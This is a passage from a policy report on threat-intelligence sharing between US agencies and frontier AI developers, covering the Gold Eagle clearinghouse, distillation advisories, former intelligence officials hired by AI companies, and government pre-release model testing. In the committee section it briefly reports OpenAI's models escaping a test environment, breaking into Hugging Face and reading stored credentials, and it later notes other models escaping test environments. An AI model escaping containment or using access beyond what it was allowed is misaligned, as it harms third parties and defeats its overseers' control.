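The existing centers saw a risk of duplication. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, welcomed the attention to sharing but argued for using the centers that already exist. There is a good practical case for this, because a new center would have to recruit members and earn their trust before it received useful reports, and big technology companies that develop AI could take part in the older ones.

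CISA slowed down because of this concern. Nick Andersen, then its head of cybersecurity, told reporters on February 3, 2026, that officials did not want to build something too similar to what private companies already had. They were also still deciding how to divide leadership between government and industry. More than six months after the Action Plan, the center existed only as "a pre-decisional memo", he said, and he knew of no launch date. As of early December 2026, the center does not appear to have opened or admitted any members.

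On September 3, 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026), a nonprofit, announced a pilot with OpenAI and an older center, the ISAC for state and local governments, to explore how AI can help those governments defend their networks. OpenAI's role is to help other organizations protect themselves, which differs from receiving warnings about its own attackers.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, has been operating since its launch on July 14, 2026. Trump ordered it on June 2 and gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form it in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, so the launch came twelve days late. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials said on launch day that Gold Eagle was already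 taking in and ranking flaws (White House, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026).

Officials created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse because AI models now find software flaws faster than programmers can fix them. Several companies may report the same flaw, and some reports turn out to be wrong. Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software there removes duplicates and ranks the remaining reports, and the institute's analysts decide which flaws to raise with the programs' makers. The makers write the patches, and the clearinghouse is supposed to quickly notify the organizations that need them.

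Developers are mainly suppliers to Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse for AI cyber threats. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that a senior White House official told reporters that models from frontier developers, including Anthropic's Mythos, would search for flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic was expected to take part and had committed to giving federal officials advance access to threat intelligence.

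A developer that finds a spy in its network would report it outside the clearinghouse. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advised clients to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. The clearinghouse also isn't meant to tell a company that a particular foreign intelligence service is targeting it. It could still help developers indirectly, because they run much of the same software as everyone else, and state attackers can no longer use the previously undiscovered flaws that Gold Eagle helps to fix.

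How much the clearinghouse will fix is uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quoted security experts a month after the launch. Alex Stamos, security chief of the company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in because private companies were already doing the work well. IBM, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had all started or joined separate coordination projects. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable "if it is executed well". But she said the team at Carnegie Mellon couldn't afford enough analysts, and without more money, reports could wait weeks or even months. Hackers can now turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within minutes.

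Moussouris also pointed out that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract spies. A state that broke into it would gain ways into many companies at once, probably including AI developers. SC Media noted that the administration had not explained at launch how it would protect the data.

Government agencies have information that private projects lack about which industries foreign hackers are currently attacking and what the hackers hope to achieve, so they can help software makers decide which flaws to fix first. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, supported that role even though he doubted that Gold Eagle would be the first place people reported a flaw. Ranking flaws this way is probably the most direct way for secret intelligence to enter the system, and the recipient would see only that a flaw ranked higher on a list.

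Some critics worry more about what the government will learn. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace Rethinking Cybersecurity Production in the Frontier Era* (2026) objects that the administration's approach expands the state's view into "proprietary algorithms and weights". It prefers decentralized disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it under widely accepted norms, and cites Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic provided Mythos directly to selected organizations. The objection doesn't fit the clearinghouse very well, since the relevant part of the order covers software flaws and includes no request for weights. Companies would have more to lose under another section, which invites developers to give officials early access to their most capable models, though that access is also voluntary and subject to confidentiality rules.

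### Warnings about copying through outputs

Agencies and companies have publicly exchanged more information about distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers, than about any other threat. Developers usually see it first because the rival's questions arrive on their servers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported it, according to *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to the Trump administration. OpenAI sent a memo about distillation to a House committee on China in February 2026. Mahmood (2026), the institute's director of AI policy, cited the memo in testimony to the committee in April.

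In an April 23 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of running campaigns to steal AI secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already blamed Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios wrote that the government had its own information about the campaigns. It would share this information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, which relied on the Financial Times. The Chinese embassy called the accusation slander.

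The NSA, the FBI and CISA issued the public advisory on September 8, four and a half months later. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the trade site MeriTalk, the agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Kelley (2026) in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

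Officials can help developers by spotting patterns across companies and by making their accusations more credible. A rival that spreads its questions over four developers may look like an ordinary heavy customer to each, but someone who sees all four sets of records can recognize the pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the firms they accuse and would gain from restrictions on them, so the same accusation from three agencies carries more weight, unless the agencies' evidence came mostly from the developers. The public can't tell how much of that evidence came from intelligence collection.

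The advisory is the best evidence that government warnings now reach the companies, but it concerns distillation, the danger they least needed to be warned about because they can study it in their own logs. They are far less able to discover that a foreign service has recruited one of their engineers.

### What passed in private

Companies and agencies communicate more than they disclose publicly. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have been privately telling the NSA and CAISI about their progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. He does not name his sources, but OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the discoveries themselves in a joint statement on December 5.

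These talks stayed secret for months, so it is harder to conclude anything from the absence of public warnings about spies. The same people could have discussed espionage just as quietly. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work on encryption. That fear would have given the officials an obvious reason to raise the subject, but he did not report that they shared any intelligence about it.

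The best-documented report about a suspected spy went from a company to the government, when OpenAI told the FBI about the recorder in its conference room. Press accounts say the company discovered the device and mention no earlier tip from an agency. The exchange worked well after that, because the bureau could look into the engineer's Saudi contacts. Nobody has claimed that an agency knew beforehand of a Saudi official's interest in the engineer. If one did, either no warning reached OpenAI or the warning was not made public.

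Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026, that government agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Because they have left government, they may not know about every current program, but they would know how the agencies usually handle such work.

OpenAI's requests also suggest that it lacked a fast, reliable channel for threat intelligence. In April 2026, nine months after the White House proposed the AI-ISAC, it was still asking for faster warnings and a real-time hub. But OpenAI wanted the intelligence mainly to catch customers misusing its models, so the request is weaker evidence about whether it was receiving warnings of espionage. Anthropic has not published another list of requests as detailed as its March 2025 letter, and it's unclear whether it got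 what it wanted or stopped expecting to.

By November 2026 the companies were also spending heavily on defenses that don't depend on threat intelligence. OpenAI had walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, according to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times report. Meta had put its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that other employees could not enter. A company would want such measures even if it received excellent warnings, but they matter more if it expects to be attacked without warning.

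### What holds the sharing back

Secrecy is the hardest limit to remove because it protects intelligence sources and spying methods. If a warning alerts the intruder, the agency may lose a source that would have told it of later attacks. The NSA also keeps some software flaws secret so it can use them for spying. Officials weigh each warning against these potential losses, and the harm to a commercial company may seem small by comparison.

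The legal worries are easier to fix, and Congress partly fixed them in 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The law protects companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share and from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. It also limits how regulators can use what companies report. But Congress has extended the law only for short periods, first to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30, according to a February description of the plan by FDD (2026), a think tank. A company deciding that September whether to join Gold Eagle could not know how long the protection would last. Wiley advised uncertain clients to talk to their lawyers and look for other safeguards, such as contract terms.

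The 2015 law also doesn't clearly cover everything developers want to discuss. Congress wrote it for attacks on computer systems, and a rival that distills a model may simply open accounts and ask questions. A developer could argue that fake accounts and evaded safeguards count as a security threat, but its lawyers might not want to be the first to test that argument by sharing customer records with a competitor. This may explain why OpenAI asked in June 2026 for legal certainty about sharing between companies.

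Companies used to meet officials through a federal council called CIPAC, whose rules gave them confidence that they could discuss incidents without legal trouble. The administration ended it in 2025. CISA set up a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in the summer of 2026, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). Its charter leaves out the protections that industry valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, also warned that industry participation could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges, in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold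 Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*.

Staff cuts have weakened CISA, the agency that would do much of the unclassified work. It lost about a third of its staff during 2025, by press estimates. Stamos said that Trump had hollowed out the agency and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators, and that rehiring people there would make more sense than giving the Treasury a new program. Moussouris noted that software makers and researchers had trusted the Carnegie Mellon team for decades and had working relationships with CISA, and that the Treasury had neither that trust nor those relationships. AI developers would probably also have to build relationships with officials they had not dealt with before.

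## What do former intelligence officials do for the companies?

A developer with no contacts in the intelligence agencies can hire people who used to work there. Since 2024 OpenAI has put a former NSA director on its board, Anthropic has set up a council of former officials, and both have hired people from the agencies for security jobs. Of these, the security staff probably do the most to protect model weights. Anthropic's council exists mainly to help the company work with the government, and almost nothing is public about what the former NSA director has done at OpenAI.

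### Paul Nakasone joins OpenAI

General Paul Nakasone ran the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's hacking operations, from May 2018 until February 2024. Trump picked him for both jobs and Biden kept him on. According to Lennon's *OpenAI Appoints Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone to Board of Directors*, the NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which handles unclassified work, and announced its AI Security Center during his tenure. A developer that wanted the NSA's help would probably start with one of those two offices.

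Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board on June 13, 2024, about four months after leaving the government. OpenAI (2024) said he could help it protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data from increasingly sophisticated attacks, and learn how AI might defend frequent targets such as hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement did not mention federal contracts or access to threat intelligence.

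OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. Its previous board had fired Altman in 2023 and lost its seats when he returned days later. The company had since broken up a safety team after several of its leaders quit (Associated Press, *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility*, Fortune, 2024). A well-known general was likely to reassure customers and regulators whatever he went on to do.

Paul Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board is part-time. He was also founding director of a national defense institute at Vanderbilt University, a research professor there and an adviser to the chancellor, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

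### What his committee can do, and what it has done

Nakasone works on security mainly through the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) formed the committee on May 28, two weeks before his appointment. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. The company also promised to consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, who had led the NSA's cybersecurity work under Nakasone, and John Carlin, a former head of national security at the Justice Department.

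The committee gained more power after a 90-day review. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that the committee would become independent and could, along with the full board, delay a model's release until safety concerns were dealt with. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

As a result of the review, OpenAI also said it would divide up information more strictly inside the company and add staff to its round-the-clock security team. It was considering an ISAC for the AI industry, ten months before the White House proposed one. OpenAI did not say who had suggested these steps, though one might expect them from a committee that included a former NSA director.

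In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and that its concerns included the security of model weights. He would not say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

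In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the testimony in a report on the company's compliance. The quoted passages do not identify the models or indicate whether theft was ever the concern.

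Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The group also could not tell whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, or what the committee knew before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to the company's research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. A human intruder who got that far could have used the same weaknesses. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

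In September 2026, the committee added another member with government experience, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at CAISI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee governs safety and security practices across the whole company.

No public document credits Nakasone personally with a decision or a security measure. As a director he can question the security chief, ask for records and vote on who runs the company, and he knows how an agency like the NSA would try to break in. He does not run the security team day to day, and his knowledge of current operations has become more dated since he retired.

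### Anthropic's advisers

Anthropic announced its 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on August 27, 2025. According to ExecutiveBiz, the members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA. The council also included Jill Hruby, who had run the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, and Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator who had served on the Select Committee on Intelligence.

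Anthropic said members of its security council would help it deepen partnerships with the government and develop standards for national security uses of AI, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. A Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE added that they would advise on uses in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and science. The announcement followed a $200 million agreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* concluded that the company was securing its place in a wealthy market, which fits the council's stated purpose well.

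Cohen and Luber could still be useful on espionage. They know how foreign intelligence services operate and how an agency decides what to tell a company, and Anthropic can call on them without employing them. But advisers cannot order anyone to fix a weakness, and the company can choose not to tell them about it. They also often have other commitments. Blunt, for instance, sat on the boards of a hospital company and of Nightwing, a cybersecurity firm.

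Richard Fontaine, an adviser who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security, holds a more powerful position. He sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board, according to Anthropic.

### The people who watch the staff

In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security. He had been in the job for about a year when staff found the recorder in a conference room. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the Intelligence Community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. Constantin noted that the newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans. Anthropic confirmed to the newspaper that it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risk. OpenAI said it treated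 protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance".

Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly increased their hiring for counterintelligence, meaning work against spies. Using data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, Reuters counted 9 such hires at Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI made 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 (Ma 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). Reuters counted people by job, not background, so some may never have worked for an intelligence agency. Both companies were also growing fast, which explains part of the rise.

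Much of the work is noticing small things. A team might look into an engineer who copies far more code than a project needs, or who becomes secretive about a new business contact. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that a spy's approach may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely starts with a request for secrets. He wanted companies to teach executives to recognize manipulation and to give colleagues a way to step in when the boss won't listen. His advice followed reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang has said he does not believe she was a spy.

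Former officials who recruited informants should be good at spotting attempts to recruit a company's employees. Former investigators also know how to interview people and preserve evidence, which matters if the FBI later takes over a case. As private employees, they can no longer get a wiretap warrant or search classified files for an applicant's name. They also have to avoid treating foreign colleagues as suspects because of where they were born, which would be unfair and could break US employment law.

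Recruits who left an agency within the past two years can usually regain a clearance without a full new investigation, provided the company has a facility clearance and work that requires access. That could spare a developer most of the six to eight months that a new applicant waits.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four frontier developers have said much less, and none appears to have publicly appointed a former intelligence official specifically to protect its AI models.

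The difference may partly reflect their age and size. Google acquired many experienced investigators when it bought Mandiant in 2022, and Microsoft has its own large threat intelligence group, so neither would need to announce hiring another former analyst. Years before it bought xAI, SpaceX hired Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired general who had led US Northern Command, but his experience was in military command rather than intelligence.

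Meta's best-known recruit from government is Dina Powell McCormick, whom it named president in January 2026. She was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, a policy job, and Meta did not present her appointment as a defense against spies.

### What the law allows

Former officials are bound for life by their promise to protect secrets, and breaking it can be a crime. Nakasone could tell OpenAI that its remote-access system looks weak, but not that the NSA had once watched Russia break into a similar one, if that was still classified. He also no longer routinely receives new intelligence. If an agency did show him something new, he would face the same limits as any cleared employee.

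Federal law also restricts what former officials may say to the government on a company's behalf. They may never try to influence officials about a specific contract or case that they personally worked on in government. Senior officials generally may not lobby their old agency at all for one year after leaving. Three- and four-star officers also may not lobby the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for two years after retiring.

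The restrictions have a large gap because the main law covers contact with officials but not most behind-the-scenes advice. Cohen left the CIA in January 2025 and joined Anthropic's council seven months later, when he still could not lobby the agency. He could still explain to Anthropic's executives how the CIA makes decisions, and they could then contact the agency themselves. The lobbying rules also barely affect directors who only attend board meetings, since that work involves no contact with agencies. There is no public evidence that any of the people named here has broken these rules.

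### Snowden's objection

The day after OpenAI announced Nakasone's appointment, Edward Snowden urged people never to trust the company or its products. Snowden leaked many NSA documents in 2013 while working as an intelligence contractor, and has lived in Russia since. He wrote that there was only one reason to appoint an NSA director, and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision*).

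He gave no argument, but one possible concern is users' privacy. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a board member who spent years defending the NSA's collection of communications might see less reason to resist a request for users' data. Nakasone's record gives the worry some basis. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden released a letter in which Nakasone confirmed that the NSA bought commercial records of Americans' internet traffic, which it could do without a warrant.

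The NSA can obtain companies' data without a former official on the board, though, because Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The documents Snowden leaked showed the agency obtaining data from Google, Microsoft and Facebook under that law. Amazon put another former NSA director, Keith Alexander, on its board in 2020, and nothing public suggests that this gave the agency access to its customers' data.

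A director could still affect what a company does voluntarily, such as how hard its lawyers fight an order. Nobody has produced evidence that Nakasone has influenced such a decision at OpenAI, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies usually have to keep surveillance orders secret. OpenAI does not seem to have answered Snowden directly. It had already said that Nakasone would strengthen its defenses and help others use AI to strengthen theirs. That is plausible, but it does not explain what would happen if the NSA asked for chat logs.

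Snowden's charge of betrayal goes well beyond the evidence, but the narrower complaint that users cannot check is fair. OpenAI could partly address it by disclosing whether Nakasone steps aside when the board discusses demands from the intelligence agencies.

### Influence and contracts

There is more evidence that such appointments help companies win contracts and political support in Washington. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) reported that AI companies were recruiting senior figures from the intelligence agencies faster than before. It attributed this to the risk that the companies' valuations would fall, which made government contracts more attractive, and to the recruits' ability to secure contracts while reassuring the administration.

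On November 2, 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. According to OpenAI, he will advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, work with US allies and help the company's teams understand what national security institutions need. That description resembles a government sales role. Driscoll said national security needs were changing faster than at any time in fifty years (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*).

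Companies have also hired people from the policy side of government. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball to lead a new policy team. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) describes him as the architect of the AI Action Plan. Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump officials to senior positions that year, one of them to its board, according to the Chinese news report *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (财联社, 2026). The plan was the administration's reply to requests from these companies. An official who expects to work for a company later has a reason to treat it gently, although there is no evidence that Ball did so.

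Anthropic's experience suggests that the influence has limits. Its council was six months old when the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026. The members may have softened the dispute privately, but they did not prevent it. OpenAI announced its agreement for the Pentagon's classified network the same month. Nakasone's two-year lobbying ban would have been ending at about that time, but no public account describes him as taking part in the negotiations, and directors do not usually conduct them.

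### Do these hires replace government help?

Former intelligence officials replace some of the security assistance that developers request from the government. Agencies do not routinely check a developer's general workforce, so a company that wants to find planted staff has to look for them itself. Former FBI and CIA officers are probably the best people it can hire for that, but they cannot supply warnings based on intercepted messages.

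Companies seem to have started hiring before Washington refused their requests. Anthropic was already recruiting for counterintelligence in 2024, before it sent the White House its eight security requests, and it recruited faster afterward. It apparently wanted government help as well as its own counterintelligence staff.

Former officials can also make government help more useful. A retired analyst knows whom to press for a declassified version of a secret report. So far, it is doubtful whether this works in practice. In November 2026 military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives called the assistance one-sided (DiMolfetta 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*).

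The administration also disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft, according to a New York Times investigation cited in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The Times found that foreign spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively.

The companies' hiring may slightly worsen the shortage of help. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for people with the right experience exceeded supply. Most federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, which is roughly the developers' starting pay for this work. An officer who leaves the FBI for a developer can protect that company well but is no longer at the FBI to warn the others.

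## What have governments wanted in return?

In 2026, a year after the companies told Washington what help they wanted, federal agencies began making requests and demands of their own. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions. The White House wanted officials to examine powerful models before anyone else outside the developer did. By December the NSA had reportedly persuaded three developers to stop a line of research. Officials rarely said they wanted any of this in exchange for help against spies. But the same government grants clearances, buys AI and licenses exports, so a developer that refuses one agency may soon need something from another.

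### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Under its $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Officials said they planned neither use, and that a supplier should not be able to veto decisions the law already governs. Anthropic answered that its models were too unreliable to run weapons alone, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can work out from data agencies may legally buy.

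Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to drop the restrictions. Amodei refused, and that day Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also announced that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic, although the formal notice that followed was narrower.

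Anthropic sued on March 9. According to its court filings, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei on March 4, just after the department finalized the label, to say that the two sides were very close on both issues. An official would be unlikely to write this to a company thought to endanger military systems, which suggests that the label was a bargaining tool. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures on March 26 while the case continued, and the court later ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. Anthropic separately challenged the label in the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it while considering the case.

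None of this was about model theft, but it matters to any developer that wants help preventing it. The agency that clears Anthropic's staff is part of the Pentagon, and so is the NSA, the most likely source of a warning about a foreign hacker. A bank that asks CISA for help is in a safer position because CISA is not one of its big customers. The government also used Anthropic's foreign employees as an argument against the company in court. A developer that tells officials it is worried about insiders has to consider that the same officials might later cite those worries as evidence that it is a risky supplier.

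The quarrel did not cut Anthropic off from the security agencies. Ten days after Trump's order its staff still had their clearances, and by the summer the company was briefing the NSA on its research. The lawsuit also showed that a developer can win. A court can strike down a label that the government has announced, but it can do much less about an official who doesn't pass on a warning. Agencies have no legal duty to share most of what they know, and the company would never learn what it had missed.

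### What the June order asks for

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order that created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, which also covers the AI models themselves. He had planned to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but dropped it hours before the signing, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final text rule out compulsory approval.

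The order's text on the White House website requires the NSA and other agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the NSA director must decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If it will be, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as companies that defend critical infrastructure.

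The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to those partners, not just before the public launch, so officials would see a model before its first outside users. In April OpenAI had asked for official help in choosing who should get its most capable tools first, so on this point the government was doing what the company had requested. OpenAI had less reason to welcome the secrecy, because agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company might therefore learn that its model is covered without learning how officials measured it.

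The order does little to protect models from theft. Trump declared it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of the instructions that follow gives developers help in guarding their weights. The closest is a condition on early access, under which officials must meet appropriate requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure. That condition addresses a danger created by early access itself, since each new place where people can use an unreleased model is another place from which a spy might steal it. Trump also told prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which would cover a thief who used AI to reach the weights but not an employee who copied them onto a drive.

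Three days later, in his memorandum to the national security agencies, Trump offered willing companies help with their security. Nothing in the public text of either document makes that offer conditional on giving the NSA early access to models. A developer could in principle accept the help without sharing its unreleased models. No public case has shown whether agencies would be as generous to such a company as to one that gave early access.

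The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any compulsory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. That statement does not limit the government's other powers. In the same month, Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models worldwide, an example developers would have known about when they read the word "voluntary" in the order.

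Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, called the order a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach, and wrote that it gave the NSA and the Treasury central roles in oversight. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider adding the 30 days to their release schedules and suggested that the voluntary framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

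### The confidential measures of August

The agencies had until August 1, 60 days in all, to design the framework. On August 5, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in Defense One that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", and the companies were pitching ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue. Two days later, Government Executive ran the story as *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, warning that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even though many details remained confidential.

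The terms are still largely unknown. A post on Alex Goryachev's personal blog lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants and describes the framework as voluntary, with up to 30 days of testing before public release. According to the post, the companies obtained protection for their intellectual property and a role in setting the threshold for covered models. Most of this is consistent with the order, but a personal blog is weak evidence, and the order places the testing before release to trusted partners rather than before public release. No public account indicates whether the companies also obtained help against spies.

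In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He named neither the models nor his sources. If he is right, the government has been privately doing something close to what Trump's order says it does not authorize. A company might still call the arrangement voluntary, since it could have released the model and accepted the consequences.

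Keeping some of this secret is sensible. A published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it, and a list of what a rejected model could do would interest attackers. But secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether officials treat companies alike. That would worry Anthropic in particular, since a court found that the same administration had punished it unlawfully. Secrecy also helps established developers, because new ones cannot read the rules.

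### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards that a company training frontier models should set up:

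- controls that track what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

None of the layers covers protection against theft. The first treats cybersecurity as a danger that models pose to others, and requires companies to make sure their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. This reflected recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had got out of test environments. The accord as Mascellino describes it contains no commitment to guard weights, vet employees or report a break-in, and the government promised no intelligence or clearances. An outside auditor might examine these practices anyway, because a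 company has to control who uses its model in order to control the model. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could come to include protection against theft.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saw the accord as Washington responding to a run of safety failures with self-regulation and only a vague reference to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

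The accord contained little, but officials found a use for it within ten weeks. In a statement about encryption on December 5, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the administration's task force on AI, called on frontier developers to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported the statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm the public. The accord's promises were vague enough for developers to sign without much thought, which also let officials apply them to encryption, a subject in none of the accord's four layers.

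### How the code-breaking pause came about

Much of the encryption that protects websites, payments and software updates depends on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A computer can multiply two huge primes in an instant, but no one has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product when they are large enough. Someone who found a much better method could read messages or forge digital signatures without stealing a password. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could also solve some of these problems, so NIST has adopted "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics.

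AI models became very good at mathematics in 2026, and developers test unreleased models on cryptography. VandeHei reported that in the private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the NSA and CAISI that their progress on the mathematics behind encryption was much faster than expected. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

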